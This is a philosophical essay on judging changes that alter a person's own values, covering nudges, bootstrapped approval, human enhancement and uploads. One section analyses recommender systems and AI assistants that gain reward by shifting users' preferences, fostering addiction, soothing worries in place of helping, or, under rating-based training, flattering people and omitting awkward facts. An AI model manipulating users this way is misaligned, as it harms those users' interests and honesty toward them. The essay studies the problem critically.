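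A complacency pill, which makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with life whatever happens, is a harder case for both Bricker and Bykvist. By their standard it looks like an excellent choice. Bricker replies that the satisfied person might not be him, because a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death. This reply helps less if he takes the pill in a hundred small doses, none of which causes a sharp break. He allows that identity may come in degrees, but he doesn't work out how much each degree should count.

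### Acting for a value not yet grasped

In Paul's example, a person makes one decision to become a vampire, and the bite changes her values. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people usually acquire new values by working at it over a long period. Her example is a student who takes a class in classical music because she suspects the music has more in it than she can hear. For now it bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to keep listening, but her aim is to love the music for the same reasons as people who understand it.

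Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she has only partly grasped. If she had to justify the class by what she values now, she could mention only her suspicion and her wish to be more cultured, which she knows miss the point. She can't yet justify it by a full love of music because she doesn't have one. A proleptic reason lets her act on what she can already see while admitting that it isn't enough. Callard distinguishes acting on such reasons from ambition, in which someone pursues a goal whose value she already understands.

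A woman who hopes to become a good mother may be in a similar position. She can spend time with her sister's children and notice how she changes. She then isn't choosing blindly between two fixed sets of values, though she still lacks the knowledge that Paul says only parenthood can give. Giang could be another of Callard's learners. He doesn't yet value frivolity, but he sees something in the way Gail lives and tries to learn it from her.

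Callard gives the later self the authority usually given to the earlier one. A music student defers to the music lover she hopes to become, because that later self will understand what she was trying to do. But a glimpse of value can mislead. Someone might join a gang because he admires its loyalty, work hard to appreciate its way of life, and end up admiring cruelty as well. He would say that he now understands what he once only glimpsed. To distinguish him from the student, we need to know whether what each of them came to appreciate was worth appreciating, and neither effort nor later conviction shows that.

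### When the number of later selves depends on the choice

If humanity made such a choice, the "selves" in Pettigrew's average would be different people, and each generation's weight might depend on how many people it contained. Suppose 8 billion people now value their present way of life at 10, as would any descendants who kept it. They value a transformation at 2, but the people it produced would value it at 12. If everybody counts equally, the transformation has the higher average once it produces more than 32 billion people, because the present generation then has less than 0.2 of the weight. Someone could therefore override the present generation's values by arranging for enough contented successors.

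Giving each generation a fixed share would prevent this, but a person born into a large generation would then count for less than one born into a small one. Weighting by connectedness would favour descendants who resembled us, and it is less clear why resemblance should matter when they are other people. A man's closeness to his next self may give him a reason to care about that self's wishes, but sharing my values doesn't make another person's welfare count for more.

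We also have to choose between averages and totals. Bricker faces this choice within a single life when he considers a man with incurable cancer who has always thought that a last year of deterioration would add nothing of value. Every year, the man gives a life of 51 years a score of 100 and a life of 50 years a score of 101. If we add up the yearly scores, the longer life gets 5,100 and the shorter one 5,050, although the man always preferred the shorter one. Bricker therefore uses the average.

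For a population, totals and averages can give opposite results about the transformation itself. Suppose 20 billion people would come after the transformation, but only 10 billion if the present way of life continued. The transformation would have the higher total, 256 billion points compared with 180 billion for staying the same, but the lower average, about 9.1 points compared with 10.

The total also depends on where we set zero. If we subtract 10 from every score, the transformation totals −24 and the present way of life totals 0, so the transformation now loses by both methods. Pettigrew notes that when options affect who exists, we need a common zero as well as a common unit. For totals, zero has to mean something like a life that is neither worth having nor worth avoiding. A person choosing for herself never needed to find that point.

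Averaging has its own problem. If the present 8 billion people were content with their way of life and had no descendants, their average would still be 10. By this measure, humanity would do better to die out than to undergo the transformation and leave 20 billion successors who would each value it at 12. Bricker's patient can reasonably decline another year that he has never wanted, but it is much harder to believe that a generation should prefer to have no successors because including them would lower the average.

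## Nudges and recommender systems: when a change produces its own approval

A woman wondering whether to have a child makes up her own mind, but governments, employers and apps also steer people towards choices that will change them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for a gentle kind of steering in *Nudge* (2008). A *nudge* changes how options are presented without removing any or making one much harder to take. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a civil servant who lists the healthy dishes first on a library cafeteria's menu, having read that people tend to pick what they see first. Customers who want a long and healthy life but usually give in to cake will then eat better by their own standards.

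Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew reads the test, we imagine asking someone after the nudge whether she is glad of it, supposing that she has all the time and relevant evidence she needs and no biases or gaps in her reasoning. Pettigrew thinks the question should be about the nudge as well as the choice, because someone who would rather make his own mistakes might be glad he ate the salad but resent the menu that nudged him towards it.

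The test also requires a view about what counts as a bias. Suppose a woman pays £140 a month into her pension and a nudge would get her to pay £200. She objects because she cares very little about her retired self. If that is a bias, the version of her that the test imagines doesn't have it and approves of the nudge, but if it is a reasonable preference, that version still objects. Pettigrew would nearly always decide which it is by the person's own account of what is rational.

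### Approval whichever way the nudge goes

In 2019, Sunstein and L. A. Paul raised the problem for the test that some nudges change the values people later use to judge those nudges. Pettigrew illustrates this with a childless man deciding whether to adopt, and gives the man's values the following scores.

| Who is judging | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The man now | 12 | 8 |
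| The man later, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| The man later, if he stays childless | 12 | 8 |

If the government nudges a childless man to adopt, he will be very glad of it, but he will also be glad if it nudges him to stay childless. Both nudges pass the test of his later approval, so the test gives the government no reason to prefer either. Giving him more information and time to think would not help, because his two possible later selves may agree on all the facts.

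The father's approval is a *bootstrapped endorsement*, approval that exists only because of the change being judged. If he had not adopted, he would have gone on preferring a childless life. The cafeteria's customers, by contrast, already wanted to eat healthily before anyone rearranged the menu. A bootstrapped endorsement can be sincere and well informed, and the change may have been a good one. But if the change would have produced the approval whether it was good or bad, the approval isn't evidence either way.

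### "I'll be glad I did it"

People reason about their own choices in much the same way. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined what she called "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. In Pettigrew's example, a man is on his sofa on a cold winter's night with a book and a cup of hot tea. He would prefer to stay there, but he goes for a run because he knows he will be glad he did.

Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's cases to show how this can go wrong, though it seems sensible. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that will clear in three months. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, she will have a different child, who faces no such risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she would not swap them for any other. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is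 still a bad reason to become pregnant now.

Deborah will presumably also be glad if she waits, because she will love that child just as much, so her future gladness doesn't favour either choice. A mother can also be deeply glad that her son exists and still believe that she should have waited, for the sake of her child, whoever that turned out to be.

Requiring approval beforehand as well as afterwards would rule out both choices, because Deborah doesn't now want a child with that prognosis and the childless man doesn't now want to adopt. But Pettigrew constructs another case in which this remedy fails.

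| Who is judging | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The man now | 120 | 128 |
| The man later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| The man later, if he stays childless | 120 | 128 |

This man prefers being a parent whether or not he adopts, but if he adopts, he will think poorly of his life and even more poorly of being childless. He is like Bykvist's man, who would prefer marriage but love his life only if he stayed single. Pettigrew thinks the would-be parent should accept mild regret about being childless, and that the government should not nudge him to adopt.

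Pettigrew's own test still requires approval at both times, but uses a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. Suppose each self gives its own values three-quarters of the weight and the other self's values a quarter. Before the nudge, the unhappy parent's life scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying childless, so the nudge fails. For the man in the earlier table, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 before the nudge and 98 afterwards. Staying childless scores 12 both times, so this nudge passes.

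Pettigrew had used the nudge that passes to show that the original test was too permissive. It passes because the father values his life at 128. If he valued it at 20, parenthood would score only 11 beforehand and the nudge would fail. A change can therefore pass by making people enthusiastic enough. Suppose someone now scores life in a cult at −100 and his present life at 12. If the cult could make him value life as a member at 400, joining would score 25 beforehand and more afterwards. Joining would then pass because of bootstrapped approval, even though that approval has only a quarter of the weight in the first calculation.

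Pettigrew has two ways to resist this. First, he allows people to give no weight to future selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. Second, he discusses a man who has not decided how much his future self should count, but who would decide to stay childless if he thought about it. Pettigrew argues that a government that nudged this man into parenthood would be abusing its power, just as it would by putting party propaganda in schools, even if the man later approved. That objection concerns who caused the change, which the scores do not measure.

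A series of nudges can also get around any before-and-after test. A single nudge from serious to frivolous would fail the test because the serious Giang would object. But someone could make him frivolous by nudging him first from serious to balanced and then from balanced to frivolous, since he would approve of each nudge both before and after it.

### Sour grapes

People may also come to approve of things they had little choice about. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. It describes *adaptive preferences*, which people form without meaning to, as they come to want only what they can get. Suppose a country closes its universities to women, and thirty years later most women there say they don't want to study. The government would be wrong to take this as evidence that the ban does no harm, because the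 ban may have produced their lack of interest.

Some philosophers reply, often with disability in mind, that this makes it too easy to dismiss what people say about their own lives. Suppose Ruth goes blind at thirty and expects to be miserable. At forty, she says her life is good. A sighted friend may think she has lowered her standards to fit her circumstances. But Ruth has lived both ways, while her friend has always been sighted and has had a lifetime to get used to it. Ruth may have discovered that life can be good without sight, as Firlik discovered that someone with dementia could be happy.

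Ruth doesn't approve of everything that has happened to her. She misses driving, and she is furious about railway stations that make no announcements. If she had learned to like whatever she got, she would probably have learned to put up with silent stations too. Because she is still critical, her approval of the rest of her life is more credible.

The women could give similar evidence. If some of them studied abroad for a year and came home still uninterested, we would have more reason to believe that study was not for them. If those who went abroad usually wanted to stay, the contentment of those at home would look more like the fox's.

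Even the best evidence of this kind is only about how good the later life is. Ruth's contentment suggests that blindness is less bad than she feared, but it isn't permission to blind her.

### A system that can change its user's mind

A nudger usually has one choice in view, whereas a recommender system, which selects what people see online, may influence the same person thousands of times. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in some state s and the user is in some state of mind θ. The system takes an action a, and a transition function

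T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the world will move to s′ and the user to θ′. As before, R<sub>θ</sub> gives scores by the standards of state of mind θ. A standard model of a decision-making system has only one reward function, so nobody has to choose between standards. Here the designer has to choose, because the system can influence which state of mind comes next.

One of their examples has the same mathematics as the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energize her, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she was tired and objected.

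If the trainer leaves Diana alone for three steps, she stays tired, and the total is 30 by the standards she holds when tired. If the trainer nudges her at every step, the total is −300 by her initial standards and 300 by her final ones. Judging each of those steps by the standards she holds at the time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | What the designer asks the system to do | Tired Diana | Unconverted Bob |
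|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | maximize the total by the first state of mind | left alone | left alone |
| Final | maximize the total by the last state of mind | nudged | converted |
| Moment by moment | score each moment by the state of mind at the time | nudged | converted |
| Natural shifts | score by the states of mind the user would have had without the system | left alone | left alone |
| Constrained | score moment by moment, but leave the user's states of mind to develop as they would have anyway | left alone | left alone |
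| Myopic | look only one step ahead, by the present state of mind | left alone | left alone |
| Privileged | use one state of mind that the designer considers correct | depends on the designer | depends on the designer |
| Unanimous | do only what every possible state of mind likes at least as well as inaction | left alone | left alone |

The final objective rewards the system for bootstrapped endorsement. It compares the score a tired Diana gives to being left alone with the score an energized Diana gives to being nudged, so the system does best by producing the self who will be more pleased with it. The system would also convert Bob, even with only one step left.

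The five objectives that leave Bob alone also leave Diana on the couch, and the two that get her moving also convert Bob. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a designer who wants to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must choose which state of mind to privilege separately for each of them. Some readers will think Diana's energized self is her better self, while others will think the trainer should respect her wish for some peace. Carroll and colleagues rate leaving her alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess.

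### Where the protective rules fail

Judging by a person's first state of mind sometimes requires the system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he will hate being a poet. By his initial standards, the assistant should get him to write poetry and then keep encouraging him, however miserable he is. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition.

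A system that looks only one step ahead isn't reliably safe either. For example, it serves clickbait that gets a better response from a reader now but leaves him disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks further ahead may avoid this, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored systems with longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a system to cultivate an addiction, which takes time to produce a reward.

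They prove a more general result about moment-by-moment scoring. Suppose a system can permanently change someone's state of mind, and the average score afterwards would be higher than any average it could achieve without the change. Then, over a long enough period, the system scores highest by making the change. For example, a change might lose 1,000 points once, because the present self hates it, but then add one point every week. It raises the total if the score is counted over more than about 19 years. If the present self's objection were twice as strong, the change would still raise the total, but only after about 38 years.

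Having the first Bob score his conversion much lower if he really hated it, to allow for all the years ahead, wouldn't settle the matter. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh that, and the first could lower his again, without end.

Moment-by-moment scoring can even favour a change that no self wants. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced she scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction totals 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Both selves prefer inaction, but the system influences her because the later self scores both options higher.

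The unanimous objective rules this out. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a generalization of Pettigrew's before-and-after test, though they note that he uses weighted averages while they use each self's own scores. The difference matters for the unhappy parent, all of whose selves prefer parenthood. The unanimous objective would allow a system to nudge him into a life he values at 12, when he could have had one he valued at 120. It handles a series of small steps better, because it counts every self the system could produce, so the serious Giang can still object to the second nudge.

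Existing methods of training AI systems resemble some of these objectives, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the match depends on simplifying assumptions. A recommender that tries to maximize clicks over time uses something like moment-by-moment scoring, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is closer to final scoring, because the raters judge each answer after reading it. This can reward flattery, a confident tone or leaving out awkward facts.

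### When later approval counts

In the model, θ stands for a person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and moods as well as values. A user who has weighed good evidence and one whom a system has worn down by repetition may therefore arrive at the same θ, though the difference between them matters when judging their approval. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food, and she is truly satisfied with her new diet. If her doctor has told her that she no longer needs to be so strict, her satisfaction is some evidence that the change was good. But in the example, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries is easier than improving her habits, and it would have soothed them just as readily if the fast food had been making her seriously ill.

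We can therefore ask whether the person would also have approved of a bad change. The converted Bob would probably welcome whatever theory the system showed him next, so his approval of the last one is weak evidence in its favor. Suppose the energized Diana thanks her trainer for most of its nudges, but complains when it sends her running on a sprained ankle. Her approval of the other nudges is then stronger evidence that they were good. The earlier and later selves may dispute which changes are bad, but they often agree on some cases, and the check can use those. The tired Diana and the energized one, for example, both think it is stupid to run on a sprained ankle. Gandhi and the killer he could become might agree on too little for the check to be very useful.

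How the change came about matters too, even when nobody could have consented to it. A child who learns to read and a child who grows up in Daniel's sect may both approve of their upbringing as adults, though neither accepted it in advance. But the child who learned to read can pick up a book that attacks her school, whereas the sect keeps its members away from books that attack it. If she still approves of her schooling after reading such a book, we have more reason to trust her approval than that of someone who has never heard an objection.

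The earlier self's acceptance mainly affects whether anyone had the right to bring about the change. Suppose that on Sunday, rested and clear-headed, Diana tells the trainer to nudge her every weekday evening, whatever she says from the couch. Her complaints on Tuesday then count for less against the trainer, because it is carrying out her plan. Bob never agreed to anything similar, and he wanted never to see conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's wishes about how their values change. They suggest letting people score the move from one state of mind to another, as well as the events themselves. Diana could then score a change highly if it came from exercise and score the same change low if it came from being shamed.

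Acceptance covers only what the earlier self understood. Giang agreed to become a little more frivolous, not to lose his seriousness altogether. Acceptance also doesn't turn bootstrapped approval into evidence. If a would-be vampire asks to be bitten, knowing that everyone who is bitten is delighted afterwards, her own delight will not be evidence of whether she chose well. She will have no complaint against the friend who bit her, but the people she feeds on may have a complaint against both of them.

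## Human enhancement and merger with machines by stages

Nudges and recommender systems change what people want but leave their abilities largely unchanged. Technology may one day also change what people can do, sense and understand, and their values would probably change too. *Enhancement* means using technology to raise abilities that are not diseased or impaired. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a *posthuman* as a being with a capacity for health, thought or emotion that greatly exceeds anything a present human could reach without new technology.

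Bostrom imagines how someone might become posthuman. Suppose this happens to Colin, who is 60. At first his bad knee heals, he remembers names and facts when he needs them, and he hears patterns in music he had never noticed. He gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a novel. He also stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football, and finds new friends who discuss things he now considers more important. By his 170th birthday he is inventing new art forms and speaking a language that has grown out of English, in which he can discuss feelings that no unenhanced person could have.

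Suppose that this language depends on implants in Colin's brain, and that he later has himself *uploaded*, so that a computer reproduces the detailed workings of his brain. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Transhumanist Values* that an upload could make back-up copies of itself and travel as information at the speed of light. Suppose it could also edit its own mind, so that Colin could delete an old affection if he found it inconvenient.

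Bostrom thinks the first steps improve Colin's life "by any reasonable criteria". At 60, Colin would be delighted about the knee. But he likes the pub, and he might hesitate if his doctor told him the treatment would make his friends seem dull. His values start to change well before he has any ability that humans lack today.

### Agar's human standard

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would probably let Colin take the early steps. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar once defended parents' freedom to enhance their future children, as long as this enriched the children's life plans instead of constraining them. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar objects to *radical* enhancement, which would take people far beyond Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived.

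Agar bases his case on *species relativism*, the view that experiences and ways of living that one species rightly values may have no value for another. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he contrasts an *objective ideal*, under which we measure how much an enhancement increases an ability, with the *anthropocentric ideal*, which he favours and under which we judge the enhancement by human standards. By those standards, Colin at 60 can accept that his new art forms would be wonderful for the man of 170 and still see no reason to want them for himself. He can also regard losing his friends as a real loss, even though the older man won't miss them.

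This version of the initial standpoint uses the values of a species instead of one person's. Blackford doubts that humans share enough values for this to work. People nearly everywhere care about their children and the security of their society, but beyond that they differ a great deal. Some widely shared values may even favour enhancement, because people in many societies seem to resent the limits of the human body. A person can have human values without wanting to stay human. Agar accepts that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but worries that radical enhancement would serve some human values by sacrificing others.

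Agar also argues that radical enhancement might create beings who no longer breed with ordinary people, and so would no longer be human in the biologist's sense. Blackford replies that any barrier to breeding would be mainly psychological. Ageless people might tend to marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species. In any case, belonging to the species is a poor guide to what Colin stands to lose, because he could lose interest in everyone he loves and still be able to father a human child.

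Blackford thinks that Agar's case depends much more on how radical enhancement would change people's values. Someone who chose it for bad reasons might still be glad afterwards, which would be another bootstrapped endorsement. One of Agar's predictions shows why this gladness should not reassure us. He expects people who no longer age to develop an extreme fear of death, because they would lose so much in a fatal accident. Suppose a car journey carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. If Colin has 20 years left, the journey shortens his expected life by about ten minutes. If he would otherwise live another 1,000 years, it shortens his expected life by nearly nine hours, and he may decide to stay at home.

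A society of people who never drove or climbed a mountain might be quite content. They would think themselves sensible and their ancestors reckless. Colin, who loves the mountains, could infer from their contentment that he too would stop minding, but he already suspected that. Blackford doubts that people would become this cautious. The life-extension researcher Aubrey de Grey predicts that they would and admits to being afraid of driving, which Blackford suggests may just be a personal quirk. But the worry about approval doesn't depend on whether this prediction is right.

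Bostrom has more faith in people who have already changed, arguing that those who have a capacity are generally better judges of its value than those who lack it. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most paraplegics find their lives worth living. Bostrom also has the impression that musically gifted people are at least as eager as others to become more musical. He thinks that if each gain in ability is rewarding up to the highest human level, it would be strange for the rewards to stop exactly there. But he admits that people may have become good at music because they already cared more about it. We could then infer little from their eagerness about what less musical people are missing.

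### Values that people may already have

Bostrom's other argument doesn't require Colin to defer to a later self. In *Transhumanist Values*, he adopts the philosopher David Lewis's *dispositional* theory, which defines value by how someone would respond under certain conditions. In Bostrom's summary, a person's values are all and only the things she would want to want if she knew them perfectly and was thinking as clearly as she could. The definition uses "want to want" because people can crave things they wish they didn't. A man who knows heroin well may crave it without wanting to crave it, in which case heroin is not a value for him.

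On this theory, Colin can have values he has never heard of. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* repeats Agar's example of a man who likes music but can't follow Bach's Mass in B minor. If he would enjoy the Mass once he knew it properly, it may already be among his musical values. Bostrom extends the idea to goods that people would need new faculties to appreciate. If Colin at 60, given perfect acquaintance with the music of his 170th year, would want to want it, that music is a value for him now. He would then be pursuing his present values by becoming posthuman, even if he now finds the idea dreadful.

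If Bostrom is right, we could start where Agar does, with the values people have before any enhancement, and might find that those values favour it. This also means that we can't learn what those values recommend just by asking people. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when the same survey asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a strict diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that people treated the first question as a game and the second as a practical choice. The second question may also have made them picture a healthier old age. Either way, a government that relied on the first answer would have misjudged what many of these people wanted.

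Vaccari reports two objections from Agar. Agar compares Bostrom to someone who buys a house without seeing it. He also points out that the theory can take away values as well as add them. Posthumans with a keen sense of smell might love the scent of dog excrement, but parents surely have no reason to enhance their children so that they love it too. This example is silly, and the new pleasure would do little harm, but the theory also applies to more serious cases. If the posthuman Colin, who knows his old friends better than he ever did, is glad to find them tedious, then on this theory Colin at 60 would already have a reason to stop caring about them.

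It matters how much a person has to change to become acquainted with something. A man who studies Bach for a year still has the ears he started with, and probably much the same tastes. If he comes to love the Mass, he has good reason to think he was always capable of loving it. Colin, though, might need a different brain to hear posthuman music properly. If he then loved it, he might have been disposed to love it all along, or the operation might have given him a new disposition. Lewis's theory, as Bostrom uses it, is about Colin's present dispositions, so it needs the first explanation. The murder pill also gives Gandhi a new taste, for killing, but that taste doesn't show what he valued before he took the pill.

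Bostrom says that even if everyone in the best position to judge approved of becoming posthuman, this would not prove that it was valuable. None of them would be perfectly rational, informed or acquainted with it, and they might change their minds if they knew more. He thinks the evidence makes a good case for its value, but one that could still be overturned.

### Whether an unknown can be a reason

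Vaccari argues that nobody can show that posthuman life would be better, and that we therefore have no good reason to pursue it. He accepts that people can choose things they have never tried, for reasons they understand in advance. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can decide to go because it is safe and he likes flying. To choose posthuman life because it is better, we would need to compare it with our own, but Bostrom himself says that our ability to imagine it soon trails off, and Vaccari concludes that something unknown cannot be a reason.

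Bostrom answers this kind of doubt with an analogy. A sage from a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so large an area probably contains great riches. In the same way, the range of possible posthuman lives is far larger than the range of human ones, so it would be surprising if humans already had all the best. But the larger range probably includes the worst lives too, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. Its size doesn't show which changes would lead to the good ones. Vaccari similarly complains that gills, wings and eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum would all take us beyond human experience, but Bostrom provides no way to rank them.

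The difficulty is greater for humanity than for Colin. Vaccari points out that a posthuman society would result from countless separate decisions by people with different values, so nobody who supports "posthumanity" can know which society they are supporting. Greater abilities may not help other people, either. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia, whose exceptional empathy would make her a fine social worker, but who uses it to sell pensioners properties that don't exist.

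Many people may also enhance themselves without wanting to. Vaccari quotes the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who imagines 100 people in identical situations competing for something like jobs or money. If 50 of them enhance themselves, they win a larger share, so the others have to follow. If everyone then ends up with the same share as before, they have gained nothing in the competition. Each person's choice was reasonable, and their new values may make them glad of it. But many of them only wanted to keep up, so their choices hardly show that they approved of the change itself.

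Still, Vaccari's rule seems too strict. A member of the tribe who knows nothing about the plains has a reason to spend a day there if he can come home at night. He might find something good, and if he doesn't, he has lost only a day. But he has no reason to burn the village and take everyone with him. Vaccari's objection is therefore strong against committing humanity to a posthuman future, but much weaker against trying a particular enhancement that people can stop using. Vaccari himself favours judging enhancements case by case, and he also argues that a vague fear of an appalling posthuman world gives us no better reason than a vague hope.

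### Blackford's stocktakes

Blackford agrees with Agar that we can plausibly choose only by our present desires and values. He doubts that any values have authority over us regardless of what we care about. But he thinks present values already allow for change, because people often value some change. Children usually want to become adults, although they sense that adults care about different things. Many people in liberal democracies like living in a society open to new ideas, even if they can't foresee which ones will win.

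Someone can be open to change and still reject some changes. Blackford worries about radical enhancement mainly because nobody has been through it yet. Someone training as a doctor can talk to older doctors and see what the work has done to them, which makes her choice a case of what Callard calls aspiration. The first person to become posthuman would have nobody to ask. Blackford compares this person to a young traveller who sets off to "find herself", but the risk is much higher.

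He therefore proposes reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with "successive stocktakes". A society might first let people live healthily to 110, see what happens, and then decide whether to aim for 130. He adds that enhancement should not weaken the sympathy people now feel for each other, since humans and posthumans who lacked it might stop cooperating or even fight.

Bostrom also recommends exploring carefully and in small steps, because people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the options better. His later paper lists conditions that would make it easier for someone to become posthuman and remain the same person. For example, the changes should come slowly, she should freely and competently choose each one, and she should keep her old memories and many of her desires and relationships. These conditions may well preserve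 her identity. But Gandhi also changes slowly and freely chooses each pill, so a person could meet the first two conditions and still become someone she would have hated.

### When the reviewers have changed

A review every generation would catch some mistakes but miss others. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually be unbearably boring. Blackford is sceptical and cites the reply that desires for food and sex keep renewing themselves. But if Williams is right, the people living for centuries will complain, and the next reviewers will hear them. If Agar is right about the fear of driving, however, the reviewers will share that fear and consider it sensible.

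Some invented numbers show how a series of reviews could fail. Suppose each enhancement reduces people's sympathy for those without it by 10%, and reviewers object only to a loss of more than 15%. If each review considers only the latest step, nobody objects, even though sympathy falls to about 35% of its original level after ten steps. If reviewers compare current sympathy with the original level, they object at the second step, when the total loss reaches 19%.

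Good records would therefore solve part of the problem, and a society could require every review to use them. But the reviewers also have to care about what they find. People who have lost 65% of their sympathy might accept the figures as accurate and conclude that their ancestors were sentimental. Under Blackford's rule, they should judge by their present values, like the first generation, and by those values there may be nothing to correct.

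A society, unlike a single person, can address this problem by letting some members wait while others go ahead. Those who go first can become the guides that Blackford says nobody has now, and those who wait still hold the older values. Uploading would make something similar possible for one person, because someone could restart an old back-up of Colin and ask what he thinks.

| Who reviews the change | Likely to notice | Likely to miss |
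|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people | side effects, boredom, benefits that never came | losses they no longer mind |
| People who have waited | neglected friends, lost sympathy | benefits they can't yet appreciate |
| An early back-up of an upload | how far that person has changed since the copy | whatever he would need new faculties to understand |

The back-up is less useful than it looks. Unless someone scanned Colin's brain at 60, his earliest copy would date from the day he was uploaded, after more than a century of other changes. The posthuman Colin would also decide whether to wake the copy and whether to listen to it. If he gave it some of his new faculties to help it understand his life, he might turn it into another judge like himself.

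People who wait also have weaknesses as judges. They may be as ignorant as Daniel was at 18, when he had never heard a fiddle, and competition may push them to catch up before they can object. Giving them a veto over everything would let the least experienced people control everyone else, but if they could only offer advice, the enhanced could ignore it.

It would make sense to give the unenhanced more power over changes that nobody can undo. Colin can stop taking a memory drug, so a mistaken approval does limited damage, and he can describe the effects to people who have never taken it. But he may be unable to return to a body that no longer exists. A society could let people try reversible changes freely, and require both the enhanced and the unenhanced to agree before it made an irreversible change widespread. The enhanced would then have to explain what was good about the change to people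 who didn't yet share their values. If they could do so only after enhancing their listeners, their case would be much weaker.

Moving slowly protects present values against drift, but some of the people who hold those values would die before enhancement became available. Bostrom notes that about 150,000 people die every day without having had access to the technology that might have made them posthuman. At that rate, nearly 550 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Enhancement could not have prevented many of these deaths, and many of these people might have refused it. But some would have wanted it by the values they already held, and they would have no say in the next review.

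### Uploads that hand over their minds

All these reviews assume that somebody will be there to conduct them. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes a sequence that could end with nobody there. Uploads in a competitive economy can hire specialized software for particular mental tasks. An upload might hire one module to do arithmetic and another to put its thoughts into words, and later a third to examine its goals and make its decisions. Some uploads might prefer to do their own thinking, but they would be less efficient and would gradually lose out to the rest.

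The result might be a society of extremely capable programs that trade, build and invent but feel nothing. This isn't certain, because a network of modules might be conscious, or minds might need consciousness to work well. But if efficiency doesn't require consciousness, competition would do nothing to preserve it.

The final standpoint fails in a new way if no one in the last society is conscious, because nobody there can be pleased or sorry. When Gandhi becomes a killer, somebody at the end is pleased, even if we don't trust his judgment. The last society's programs might still report that they approve of everything that produced them, but that report would be worthless, and so would an absence of complaints.

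In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), a possible future self writes to a present human, describing how good its life is and hoping that the reader will choose it. Colin might find such a letter moving, but he couldn't tell from the words alone whether its writer had any experiences, because a language module with none could write one just as well.

Judging each step by the values of the self who takes it does little better. An upload that outsources its arithmetic to a module gives up something it hardly values and saves a lot of time. Each later step may look just as reasonable, especially when refusing it means falling behind. If experience fades gradually, the upload may not notice, and the module that speaks for it may keep reporting that all is well. At some point, the upload also outsources the job of assessing what it has gained and lost.

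Yet the first Colin and the uploads that follow him might agree about the final outcome. Gandhi's successors come to want what he abhorred, but most of these uploads could be horrified by an empty world for as long as they could feel horror. Looking back from the last stage would never reveal this shared horror, and neither would reviewing one module at a time. Someone would have to show the conscious uploads the whole sequence while they could still stop it.

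Even then, if only one upload stopped, it would lose its place to one that carried on. Bostrom therefore argues that avoiding this outcome may require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could limit the competition. Such an authority could keep the uploads from giving up their own minds to compete, but it could also keep them from ever revising the values of whoever set it up.

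## The galaxy-sized self: judging by what an idealized version of us would want

Bostrom's single authority might protect its founders' values, but it would also protect their mistakes. A possible remedy is to judge a long change by what the people at the start would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Colin at 60 can't tell whether posthuman music would be worth losing his friends, but a wiser version of him at the same age might be able to. The wiser Colin's approval would be an *idealized endorsement*.

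In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the theory behind this proposal, *idealizing subjectivism*. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealization. A moral realist might agree that a fully informed person would value kindness, but would say that she had noticed that kindness is good. According to idealizing subjectivism, her idealized self's attitude makes kindness good for her, so there was no prior fact about its goodness for her to notice.

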